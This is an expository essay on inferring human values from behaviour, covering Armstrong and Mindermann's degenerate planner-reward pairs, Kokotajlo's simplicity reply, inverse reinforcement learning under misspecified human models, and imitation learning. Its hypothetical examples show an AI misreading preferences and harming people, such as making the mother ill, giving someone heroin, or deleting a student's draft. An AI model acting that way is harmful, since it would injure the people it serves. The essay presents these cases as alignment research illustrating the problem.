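An AI that can't find $R$ might hope to act cautiously and do fairly well whatever $R$ is. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, limits how well this can work. Define the *regret* of the AI's policy $\pi_{AI}$ as the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward function. For any policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible:

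$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_{AI}, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi', R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

This follows from considering the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. If the AI's policy scores in the lower half of that gap, the AI loses at least half the gap compared with the best policy. If it scores in the upper half, reversing every score makes the worst policy the best, and the AI again loses at least half the gap.

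Suppose lunch is either cake or salad, and one is worth 1 to the mother and the other −1. An AI that always serves cake loses 2 a day if salad is the better choice. An AI that alternates between them loses 1 a day on average whichever is better, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

### Cake every day

Now suppose the mother chooses her own lunch and always takes the cake. Her family would say that she wants to stay healthy but gives in to temptation. We call this explanation the intended pair, $(p, R)$. The table compares it with five other pairs that predict the same behaviour.

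| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p, R)$ | To stay healthy | Sensibly, except that cake tempts her | Serve salad and keep cake out of sight |
| A rational cake lover | Cake, more than health | Sensibly | Bake more cake |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | By a fixed script that ignores her wants | Anything, since every outcome scores zero |
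| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what she does | Takes the act with the highest immediate score | Keep her behaving as she does, mistakes included |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Not to do what she does | Takes the act with the lowest immediate score | Stop her from doing whatever she was about to do |
| $(-p, -R)$ | To be ill | Mostly defeats her own aim, though cake is a rare success | Make her ill |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs built from $\pi$ *degenerate*. The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the act her policy prescribes and 0 to every other act, so a wrong number she dials counts as the number she wanted to dial.

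The last pair reverses every value. The planner $-p$ flips the sign of each score and then does what $p$ would do, so $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. The pair fits her behaviour, but an AI that maximises its reward function, $-R$, would minimise $R$.

Less peculiar theories of what a person wants can be just as dangerous. A commenter under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay by Armstrong, considers someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Her mistake may be drinking coffee, because she would rather not depend on it, or it may be avoiding heroin, because she would want more after trying it. An AI could make either theory fit everything she does by adjusting its account of her irrationality, but the first would lead it to help her give up coffee and the second to give her heroin.

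### Simplicity and the degenerate pairs

The paper's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the bad pairs. A universal prior gives short explanations more weight, but that isn't enough to rule out the explanation that a woman secretly wants to be ill.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the mother's policy is a million bits long. Every compatible pair contains a program for her policy, because running $p$ on $R$ produces it, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The three degenerate pairs are within perhaps a few dozen bits of the shortest possible pair. $(p_\pi, 0)$ is the policy program plus an instruction to ignore the reward. $(p_g, R_\pi)$ adds to the policy program a line that returns 1 when an act matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and a loop that picks the act with the highest score. $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ adds two minus signs to that.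 Likewise, negating both parts of any pair $(p, R)$ gives $(-p, -R)$, which is two minus signs longer.

This doesn't show that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but state this only as a conjecture. Their main reason is that the intended pair describes a person's errors in detail. They cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that matched our judgements would have to specify how much of each price reflected taste and how much reflected the digits. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they treat either all of a person's actions as errors or none of them.

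They add that people disagree about what counts as an error, so a description of her behaviour may not be enough to reconstruct the map. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. The answers conflicted, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

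Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out $(p_\pi, 0)$, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated rules out all three degenerate pairs, but an AI could still conclude that the person follows fixed rules and wants nothing in half of all situations, and wants to do exactly what she does in the other half.

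The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every rival takes a billion symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one that can briefly express operations such as "ignore the reward" or "reverse the sign". They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

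This problem is more serious here than it was for prediction. A predictor that starts with a poor choice of language recovers, because its wrong forecasts eventually outweigh the initial bias. But compatible pairs always give the same forecasts about the person, so no amount of data changes their relative weights. If a language favours the wrong pair by 500 bits at the start, that pair will still be ahead by 500 bits after a lifetime of observation.

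### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also show that simplicity is no guide to physics, a conclusion few people accept. Let $C$ be the initial conditions of the universe, $L$ its laws and $E$ everything that happens, so that $L(C) = E$. This equation also has degenerate solutions. The universe might have begun empty, with "then $E$ happens" as its only law, or the initial conditions might already contain all of $E$, with laws that do nothing. Both descriptions are only slightly longer than the shortest one that generates $E$. The true laws are complicated, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing.

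He also proposed that the intended pair may itself be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. The degenerate pairs all contain a program for $\pi$. If the shortest such program runs the intended planner on the intended reward, then each degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus a wrapper, and the intended pair would be the shortest of all, if only by a few bits. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result about the degenerate pairs. It is also consistent with their claim that the intended pair is complicated, because a complicated pair can still be the simplest one that generates the behaviour.

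Armstrong answered that physicists have a different aim, which is to predict what happens or would happen. This corresponds to finding $\pi$. Once they can do that, they don't need to determine how much is due to the laws and how much to the initial conditions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites as one who didn't. But two theories of a woman's preferences can agree on everything she does and still lead an AI to do opposite things to her. A commenter observed that physics would have a similar problem if anyone cared about the angels.

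Kokotajlo countered that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. If someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, the history of the world would be the same under the law "then $E$ happens", which implies that posting them would have been safe. This is a fair point about a record of actual events, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the ambiguity remains even then.

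Another commenter noted that a scientist sees a law of physics act on many successive states, whereas an AI sees a person's planner act on only one reward function, hers, and sees only the resulting behaviour. This reply to the physics comparison explains better than the others why ordinary scientific method works less well here.

The two also disagreed about how long a description of the intended pair must be. Armstrong compared the pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, one of the woman's behaviour and one of her errors. Such a file must be longer than one that contains only the behaviour, unless the errors can easily be derived from the behaviour. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed what Armstrong had to prove, since under Kokotajlo's hypothesis they can be. Armstrong granted that this might be true, but nobody had found a simple way to derive them, and he took that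 as evidence against the hypothesis.

Someone else suggested that if $N$ decompositions have roughly the same complexity, the intended one has only about a one in $N$ chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo objected that picking the simplest theory isn't the same as picking at random, because a theory with a needless complication is always a little longer than the same theory without it.

### Kokotajlo's own doubts

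Kokotajlo did not believe his hypothesis. He suspected that simplicity was insufficient, and gave some reasons in an appendix. One is that the universal prior does not penalise programs for running slowly. A simple universe might produce beings who simulate ours and write his entire policy in giant flaming letters. A program that runs that universe and reads the letters could be very short and reproduce his behaviour, but it would have nothing to do with what he wants. He thought a prior that also penalised slow programs might do better.

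Kokotajlo also considered a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, and only when others are watching. One theory is that he does care, and a long list of excuses explains his lapses. A simpler theory is that he wants people to think he cares. Kokotajlo was inclined to accept the simpler theory, so in this case ordinary judgement seems to follow Occam's razor.

His most important doubt was whether a good theory of the brain would contain a planner and a reward function at all. It may have a dozen interacting parts, and people would then have to argue about which parts an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises a related worry, that inverse reinforcement learning recovers a person's overall preferences rather than the reward that helped produce them. A single score for each outcome also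 hides the structure of human values, in which some things matter for the sake of other things.

### How much of the argument survives?

The first theorem holds, and Kokotajlo never disputed it. He also accepted that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. The conjecture that the intended pair is much longer remains unproven, and he was right that the paper's arguments for it are weak. But even if he is right about everything else, the intended pair can be shorter than the degenerate pairs by at most the length of a wrapper, and more data will not increase that difference.

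A small advantage in simplicity might be useful. If the two minus signs in $(-p, -R)$ take ten extra bits to describe, the reversed pair gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the intended one. An AI that acted on the weighted average of the two rewards would follow the intended values at almost full strength. The pair with no reward wouldn't affect its choices, because it scores every outcome the same.

The ten bits depend on a convention. Control engineers often write a cost function and minimise it, where a computer scientist would write a reward function and maximise it. If the shortest program for the mother's behaviour contains a table of numbers and a routine that picks the smallest, the table could be read as a list of what she wants or of what she wants to avoid. An AI that assumed the table was her reward function would get every value backwards, even though it had found the right program.

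Armstrong wasn't especially worried about the degenerate pairs, which he thought two bits of extra information could rule out. He expected other pairs, almost as bad, to fit the new information too. These are probably the greater danger, because a pair that gets nearly everything right but treats skipping tablets as one of the mother's goals would be hard to notice, and her behaviour would never contradict it.

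### Normative assumptions

Telling a person's aims from their errors requires an assumption that observation alone can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. One example is that people are not always wrong about how to get what they want. This rules out explanations in which a person wants the opposite of what their behaviour suggests and always chooses wrongly. A more specific example is that it is an error to let the digits of a social security number affect how much one will pay for something, but not an error to pay more for chocolate that tastes better.

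Many ordinary inferences rely on unstated assumptions of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players in which economists assumed that a server wants to win the game, and assigned a reward of 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the economists could infer from the choice of serves what the players believed about their chances. They attributed suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. If a player had wanted to entertain the crowd instead, the same serves would have been evidence of something else.

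Even finding an inconsistency in someone's behaviour requires an assumption. A commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* suggested looking for people who make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose someone swaps an apple and an egg for a banana, the banana for a cherry, and the cherry for an apple. He has his apple back but has lost the egg. If he would also accept ten eggs for an apple, he evidently values eggs, so he seems to have neglected a small loss. The commenter acknowledged that this works only if the trader doesn't enjoy trading for its own sake.

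Stronger assumptions let an AI infer more. Suppose we assume only that a person who is learning will eventually do about as well, on average, as the best fixed strategy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that in general her behaviour then reveals only her favourite action in each state, not how she ranks the others. A common stronger assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that she chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If she picks cake over salad at 73 lunches out of 100, the model implies that cake is worth about one unit more to her, since $\ln(73/27) \approx 1$. This assumption produces definite numbers, but it counts every temptation as a preference. To avoid this, researchers have built models of particular human errors, but each model contains its own judgement about what an error is.

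People disagree about how many assumptions an AI would need. One of Armstrong's commenters thought a few obvious ones would do. He had picked up a knife that morning and used it to make a sandwich rather than stab himself, and he argued that an AI that assumed this was broadly what he wanted could discard an enormous number of absurd reward functions. Armstrong replied that a great many bad ones would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand. The commenter asked why a learner couldn't generalise from a reasonably large set of examples. When Armstrong asked him to spell out the assumptions, he proposed scoring each pair of planner and reward function on how well the planner predicts such acts, how well the reward function favours them, and how simple both are. He offered this as a rough attempt and did not test it. It seems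 likely to prevent the most grotesque errors, but examples on which everybody agrees, like the sandwich, won't show an AI how to interpret harder cases like the cake.

If the AI asks people which of their acts were mistakes, their answers are also acts, as Armstrong pointed out. When a woman says "I should have had the salad", her policy includes that remark, so the degenerate pairs predict it along with her choice of lunch. To use the remark as evidence that her choice was a mistake, the AI has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That assumption seems sensible in many cases, but it is normative, and people do misreport what they want.

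### Experiments and brain scans

An AI could also run experiments. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who plays slot machines and learns which one pays best, while an observer sees only which machine she chooses. Suppose the machines pay out on 80% and 40% of plays, but she fails to notice half of her wins. She will behave exactly like an attentive person whose machines pay out on 40% and 20% of plays. The researchers prove that no method based on her choices alone can tell these two cases apart, however long she plays.

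An observer can detect some biases by intervening. If the observer makes one machine fail many times in a row, an unbiased player will give up on it, but a player with a strong confirmation bias will explain the losses away and carry on. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough for a given level of confidence. The test can fail for a player who doesn't notice a fixed share of her wins, because a forced loss looks the same to her as to anyone else. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias.

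Their method assumes that the player wants to win and learns in a specified way. Without that assumption, a player who stays at a losing machine might just like its lights. Experiments reveal more of the player's policy, which is useful because no real AI starts out knowing all of it. But experiments can't resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which remains even when the policy is completely known.

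Looking inside a person's head might reveal more. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell which is correct, because she would be reasoning from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. But the observer would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob and winning.

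Even complete access to the mechanism may not be enough to show which acts are mistakes. Armstrong imagines a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Even though we know its whole program, we could say that the switch forces the machine to act against its wishes, frees it from a constraint, or changes what it enjoys. A human brain gives us far more evidence, but the same question applies to drugs, propaganda and brain surgery.

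People still understand each other fairly well. They often agree about who is making a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong later suggested that evolution gave people similar machinery for understanding themselves and others, so when they assign aims to someone, they feel they are simply seeing those aims. A superintelligence without that machinery could predict everyone perfectly and still conclude that people are always rational, and in his view it would not be wrong about any fact.

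### Sezener's framework

Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, had proposed applying the universal prior directly to this problem. He objected that existing methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume too much, for example that people act almost optimally or that their rewards never change. His framework represents a person as two programs. A reward program $p_R$ reads her observations $o$ and outputs rewards, and an agent program $p_A$ reads the observations and rewards and outputs her actions $a$. After $n$ steps, the weight of a reward program is

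$$m(p_R \,\|\, a_{1:n}, o_{1:n}) = \sum_{p_A\,:\ p_A(p_R(o_{1:n}),\, o_{1:n})\, =\, a_{1:n}} 2^{-(\ell(p_R) + \ell(p_A))}$$

The sum covers every agent program that, combined with $p_R$, reproduces all her actions. A short reward program gets a high weight if some short agent program can produce her actions from its rewards. Sezener notes that no computer can calculate this sum exactly, and suggests using approximations or a prior that takes running time into account.

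Armstrong and Mindermann's construction shows that computing power isn't the main obstacle. A new agent program can contain any reward program $p_R$ and any agent program that works with it, while ignoring rewards from outside. It produces the same actions when paired with a reward program that always outputs zero. If this repackaging adds 20 bits, the hypothesis that she wants nothing keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of any other hypothesis, including the correct one, however long the AI observes her. If the correct programs are even slightly longer than the shortest ones that produce her behaviour, the hypothesis that she wants nothing may have more weight than the correct one. A reward program with every sign reversed is also only a few bits longer than the original.

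The assumptions Sezener removed were unrealistic, but some of them defined what the AI should count as a mistake. His justification for the separate reward program, that brain areas such as the striatum generate reward signals, suggests a possible replacement. Engineers could try to record those signals instead of guessing at $p_R$. They would then be assuming that whatever produces a strong signal there is good for the person. That assumption is alarming because it would treat heroin as good for a heroin user.

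Sezener suggested inferring the values of "good" members of society, removing any values that make no sense for a machine, such as the enjoyment of eating, and giving an AI a mixture of the rest. Someone would have to decide who the good members are, because his equation can't identify them.

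## How far do wrong assumptions about people distort the result?

Behaviour alone can't show which acts are mistakes, so any method that infers values from behaviour has to assume something about how people choose. Every assumption in common use is at least slightly wrong. Researchers have tried to find out whether slightly wrong assumptions lead to only slightly wrong values, which would be tolerable.

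### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of situations and actions, such as where a taxi was and which way its driver turned. Programmers supply a *behavioural model*, which predicts what somebody with a given reward function would do. The program tries a reward function, uses the model to predict behaviour, compares the prediction with the record, and adjusts the reward function to narrow the gap. It repeats this until the match stops improving. The reward function is often a weighted sum of features, such as minutes, hills and tolls. If the simulated drivers use toll roads more than the real ones do, the program makes tolls count more heavily against a route.

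Inferring what people want from their choices can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe a 2008 model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers that predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a test sample. They also describe a Google Maps system that learned from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But drivers are usually fairly good at choosing routes that suit their goals, whereas people choose less well when deciding what to eat for breakfast.

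The most common behavioural model is the Boltzmann rationality applied earlier to cake and salad, also called noisy rationality. In full, it gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action to the person, including later rewards, and $\beta$ is how reliably they pick the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost always choose the best option.

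Suppose a man wants to diet but eats a doughnut on 75% of mornings. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\,\big[Q(\text{doughnut}) - Q(\text{abstain})\big] = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

With $\beta = 1$, the method infers that the doughnut is worth about 1.1 units more to him than abstaining. An AI acting on this reward function would keep him supplied with doughnuts. Raising $\beta$ to 2 halves the gap, but no positive $\beta$ reverses it, because the model assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one.

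### Early attempts to include people's errors

An obvious remedy is to include the temptation in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 when eaten and −6 one step later, while lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 2 when eaten and 6 one step later. Lunch is worth more in total, 8 compared with 4. With $k = 1$, a woman who is nine steps from the doughnut shop and eleven from the café values the doughnut at 0.45 and lunch at 0.63, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, she values the doughnut at 7 and lunch at 2.2, so she goes in.

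The program of Evans and colleagues considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs and impatience, and in whether they foresee their own temptation. It then calculates how probable each of them is, given the observed behaviour. In one test, a simulated person went to a doughnut shop twice and once took a long way round to the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could only treat the detour as noise. The program could explain the detour as a way to avoid the shop, and gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three journeys, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven points. Because people were almost evenly split, the experiment is better evidence that the program's estimate reflects people's uncertainty than that it is right.

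A model that attributes the wrong kind of error to people can be worse than one that assumes they make none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

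They therefore tried to learn the errors from data. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small mazes, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. They scored each method by the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function. Assuming that the agents were optimal scored 67% on average, and assuming noisy rationality scored 80%. A neural network that learned how the agents planned scored 89.5%, but it was given the true reward function for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. Some individual results were far below the averages. When the program assumed that a noisily rational agent was optimal, the inferred reward function scored only 8.5%.

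Errors can even be useful to an observer who models them correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so an observer can't learn their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, which lets the observer infer what they want.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

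Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact condition. Let $f$ be the assumed behavioural model, $g$ the way people really choose, and $R^*$ the true reward function. With unlimited data, the program settles on a reward function $R_H$ that satisfies

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The wrong assumption is harmless if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^*$, for instance by ranking every policy in the same order. This happens exactly when real people behave as the assumed model predicts for some reward function equivalent to their own.

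A wrong value of $\beta$ passes this test, because a person with $\beta = 2$ behaves like one with $\beta = 1$ and doubled rewards, and doubling every reward leaves their ranking the same. The error would matter to an AI that weighed one person's wants against another's. The dieter fails the test if he really prefers to abstain, since a noisily rational person with that preference would abstain on most mornings.

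Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concluded that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. The logarithm in the doughnut calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose a man leaves his front door unlocked one morning in 1,000, but the assumed model puts the frequency at one morning in 100,000. The two frequencies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the values inferred from them differ by 4.6 units, four times the doughnut gap.

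Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reported a more hopeful result in 2022. They found conditions under which the error in the reward function stays in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that many of the 2022 results require the fit to the data to have a single, sufficiently sharp peak, and that nobody has shown that this is typical. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, because a reward function and its exact opposite are close by that measure if all the rewards are small.

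### People who are still learning what they like

These methods mostly assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, but people often discover their tastes through experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell consider a program that must estimate a person's reward function while the person is still experimenting. Someone might try every genre of film before settling on thrillers.

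Suppose only that a viewer's regret, the total enjoyment she loses by not always watching her best genre, grows more slowly than the number of films she watches. A program can then do almost as well as she does by recommending whatever genre she watched last. If every film is worth between 0 and 1 to her, the program's recommendations lose at most one point more in total than her own choices, because they repeat those choices one step late.

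A woman who watches only thrillers loses nothing by doing so, whether she finds everything else boring or enjoys all genres equally, so a program can't learn from her choices how she ranks the other genres. Any estimate must be far from the true reward function under at least one of these two possibilities, so in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to the number of films, whatever the method. If the thrillers disappeared from the catalogue, the program would have no basis for suggesting a replacement.

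The guarantees improve if we assume that she chooses by noisy rationality, using her current estimate of her own tastes, and that her estimates approach the truth. The program can then convert the share $p(a)$ of her choices that went to each genre into a score. Up to a constant,

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln p(a) - \text{the average of } \ln p \text{ over all genres}\Big)$$

If she learns at a typical rate, the program's average error falls roughly with the square root of the number of films, so a hundred times as many films cut it to about a tenth. The proof extends to tasks with many different situations. The guarantee requires the program to know $\beta$, and it is weaker when she rarely chooses some of the options. The researchers conjecture that a program could also match her choice probabilities at a similar rate.

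For the dieter, this formula gives scores of 0.55 and −0.55, again a gap of 1.1. By the theorem, the gap will become accurate if he is learning what he likes and choosing accordingly, but the theorem doesn't cover someone who already knows what he wants and keeps failing to do it.

### Learning from people who all fall short

An AI could also watch many people whose errors differ. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without the noisy-rationality formula. For each person $k$, they state a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. They then keep only the reward functions $r$ that satisfy

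$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

where $d_k$ records how often person $k$ takes each action in each state, and $d$ ranges over every way of behaving that the environment allows. Each new person can only shrink the set of surviving reward functions. They prove that the set can close in on the right ones even if nobody behaves nearly optimally, provided that the group as a whole demonstrates enough of the good choices.

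One experiment simulated people in a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each person knew one shortcut and ignored the rest. The shortfall was the gap between the inferred reward function's score for its top-ranked behaviour and its score for the truly best behaviour, so zero would be perfect. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the method being tested fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of a standard method based on noisy rationality fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The standard method tends to treat frequent acts as valuable, and 19 of the 20 people ignored any given shortcut.

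They also trained a small language model to rate solutions to arithmetic problems, using five simulated teachers who could each operate only one of five calculating tools. On average, the model rated a fully correct solution above a slightly flawed one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard method and 50% for random guessing.

The results depend on the stated limits being true. If a limit is too strict, it removes the correct reward function, and no later observation can restore it. When the limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. A reward function that scores everything the same is never ruled out, because all behaviour is equally good under it. To avoid choosing it, they pick the remaining reward function that most favours the demonstrators' behaviour over some behaviour known or assumed to be much worse.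 To use this method on the dieter, somebody would have to say beforehand how badly he eats by his own standards.

### People who look only a short way ahead

Standard methods assume that people add up consequences into the indefinite future. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, instead assumed that people look a limited distance ahead, and that this distance varies from moment to moment. Their program trains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

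On new episodes, it correctly predicted 65% of people's actions in the crossing task and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. A program that imitated the participants without inferring a reward function did better, with 69% and 79%.

It is less clear whether the new assumption improved the estimate of what people wanted, since nobody knows the participants' true reward functions. The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Two runs of the same method agreed only slightly better in the crossing task and about equally well on the highway. A more realistic account of planning therefore changed the inferred values only a little, although it changed the forecasts considerably. This could mean that the standard estimate was already sound, or that both methods share the same faults.

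### The economists' version

Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, in a field called *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust show that its formula is nearly the same as that of inverse reinforcement learning, but that it explains the randomness in people's choices differently. In the economists' models, a person always does what is best for them at the time, but the observer can't see all their reasons, such as a bad night's sleep or a fresh batch of doughnuts. One early method of inverse reinforcement learning treats the same randomness as the person's mistakes.

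His behaviour is the same under both explanations, but they differ on what would help him. If the mornings without a doughnut are errors, he now gets 0.75 × 1.1, or about 0.82 units a morning, and an AI that always served him a doughnut would raise this to 1.1. If he had good reasons on those mornings, his freedom to choose is worth $\ln(e^{1.1} + e^{0}) \approx 1.39$ by the economists' formula, and the same AI would lower this to 1.1.

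Economists often also assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The mother who skips her tablets because she wrongly blames them for her dizziness doesn't fit this assumption. A program that relied on it would assume she knows the tablets are harmless, and might conclude that she doesn't much mind the risk of a stroke. Rawat and Rust warn that newer methods which never estimate these probabilities still rely on the assumption implicitly.

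Behaviour also reveals only differences between values, so economists often fix the value of one action in each state. In a model of people who read serial fiction, for example, giving up the story is worth zero. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit existing behaviour perfectly and still predict wrongly when circumstances change. Forecasts can be good when the assumptions are roughly right. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted such a model to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. Rawat and Rust nevertheless find relatively little work on boundedly rational people.

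### Would more data or greater intelligence help?

More data reduces errors due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the doughnut gap is about 0.65 to 1.55 after 100 mornings and 1.05 to 1.14 after 10,000. If the man would really rather abstain, the extra 9,900 mornings only make the AI more confident in the wrong answer.

The kind of data can matter more than the amount. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell proved that preferences are easier to identify from decisions made under greater uncertainty, and that such decisions can reveal them exactly even when the person doesn't decide optimally. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. If she weighs the two possible mistakes sensibly, she considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer couldn't learn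 this from her decisions about patients who were obviously ill or obviously well.

Greater intelligence should help too. Some of the errors in the maze experiments came from the neural network's inaccurate planning. For an agent that made no mistakes, Shah and colleagues recovered 98% of the possible reward with an exact planner and 87% with the network. A more intelligent system would also notice that noisy rationality predicts the dieter's behavior badly, since he pays for a diet app and sometimes takes a longer route to avoid the bakery. It would look for a better model, which would probably include something like temptation.

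But a model that predicts behavior better can infer values less accurately. One version of Shah and colleagues' program learned how the agents planned and what they wanted at the same time, without assuming that they were competent. For the agent that made no mistakes, this version predicted 72% of the moves in new mazes, while a version that started from the assumption that agents are roughly competent predicted 64%. Averaged over all twelve agents, however, the reward functions learned without the assumption earned about 3% of the possible reward, and those learned with it earned about 86%.

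## Could an AI copy people instead of inferring their values?

Every method of inferring values requires deciding which of a person's acts were mistakes, and observation can't settle that. An AI that copies people avoids the problem by predicting what a person would do in its place and doing that. Researchers call this *imitation learning*. The woman who loves cake, the woman who wants to be ill and the woman who wants nothing all eat the same lunch, so an AI that only has to predict the lunch doesn't need to tell them apart.

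Suppose the daughter runs her mother's care from a laptop for several years. She reads the carers' reports, orders groceries and decides when to call the doctor. An AI could record what she sees and types, and then type in her place. It would use Solomonoff induction to assign a probability to every possible next message, then choose one at random according to those probabilities. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error of the AI's predictions while she is typing, but after the AI takes over, it no longer has new messages from her to correct its predictions.

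### Copying compared with maximising learned values

Supporters of imitation argue that a copy of a person will handle new situations more like a person than an agent that maximises learned values would. With enough data, the best explanation of the daughter's messages is the process in her that produces them, and the same process determines what she would type next year. A value learner also assumes that her behaviour can be split into an aim and a way of pursuing it. If it gets the aim slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser can turn that into a large error.

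Wyeth (2025), in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, adds that an AI that serves someone's values needs both a detailed model of that person and a stable motivation to follow the values in the model. A faithful copy needs only the model, because when the model runs, it pursues her values as she would. Wyeth concedes that a faithful copy is hard to make, since it must keep acting like her in new circumstances and over long periods.

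The drawback of copying a person is that the AI shares that person's limits. An AI that played Go by predicting the champion Lee Sedol's moves would play about as well as he does, and would lose to AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. An AI that inferred from his games that he wanted to win could pursue that aim better than he did. But if it inferred the wrong aim, it might do far worse than the copy.

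There are some ways around this limit. A copy that ran a hundred times faster than a brain could do a century's work in a year, although its ideas would still be the kind the original person might have had. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests having the AI copy a person who already has an AI assistant. In his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, he describes a person who leaves basic movements to one AI while demonstrating a complicated task to another.

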